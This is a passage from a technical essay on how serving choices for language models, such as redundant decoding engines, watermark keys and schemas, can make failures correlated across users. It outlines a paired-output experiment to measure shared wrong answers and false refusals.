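A second decoding engine protects against a bug only if the first engine alone has it. The same bug can affect two engines, as vLLM's storage flaw did. A second engine also does not remove the bias caused by blocking tokens or correct a faulty schema.

Dividing customers between engines also does not reduce the expected number who are affected. If each engine has a 10% chance of a serious bug in a given year, a provider with one engine has a 10% chance of a failure that affects everyone. With two engines that fail independently and each serve half the customers, the chance that everyone is affected falls to 1%, but the chance of at least one failure rises to 19%. Birman and Schneider made a similar point about computer networks. Anthropic's variety of hardware limited the spread of its token-selection bugs but also made them harder to diagnose.

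Developers could instead use a second engine only for testing, which would cost less than serving customers with both. Two engines that enforce the same schema exactly should allow the same tokens at every step, apart from optional choices such as spacing. Developers could run both before a release and investigate any difference. Knight and Leveson's results are a reason for caution, though, because this comparison would miss any mistake that both engines share.

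### The missing test

No published experiment measures how much a commercial sampling intervention correlates failures across users. Guo and colleagues studied small models and repeated answers to a single request, and Google's live watermark test compared ratings, not joint errors. A provider could extend the watermark test suggested earlier to all four interventions, comparing paired outputs from the same model with each one on and off:

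1. Choose a few thousand prompts from real use. Include short answers, fixed formats and several languages, as well as different prompts that lead to the same stock phrase.
2. Send every prompt in separate requests, as different users would, and keep all other settings the same.
3. Repeat the test with many watermark keys. For the other interventions, vary the steering vector, schema, engine or filter.
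4. Score every answer, then count how often two users both receive a wrong answer or a false refusal.

With 2,000 prompts, 20 keys and two answers per combination, the test would produce 40,000 pairs. If every answer had a 5% chance of being wrong and errors were independent, both answers would be wrong in about 100 pairs. A failure correlation of 0.05 would raise this to about 195. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the count would probably exceed 100 even without the intervention. The provider should compare both this count and average quality with and without the intervention.

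In the earlier example, the choice of key alone gave measured accuracy a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Averaging over 20 keys would reduce that to about 1.5 points. Pairs that share a prompt or a key are not independent, so error bars should come from resampling whole prompts and whole keys.

Pairwise correlations alone don't determine how often a large group fails together. Suppose three users each get a wrong answer half the time, and the correlation between any two of them is zero. All three might fail together on a quarter of questions, with exactly one failing on the rest. Or exactly two might fail on three quarters of questions and nobody on the rest, so the three never all fail together. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that all 67 models in one test failed together on 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate that their pairwise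 correlations implied. That figure rests on only 17 problems, but it is a good reason to report how many users fail on each prompt as well as the average correlation.

Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The same method might reveal a watermark key that favours "Yes", since the model, when unsure, would accept both claims more often with that key than with others. The method would miss cases where the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

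Such a test is impractical for very rare failures. If one answer in a million fails and failures are independent, both answers fail in only one pair in a trillion. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly argues that when failures of life-critical software have to be extremely rare, experiments cannot establish that separate versions fail independently.
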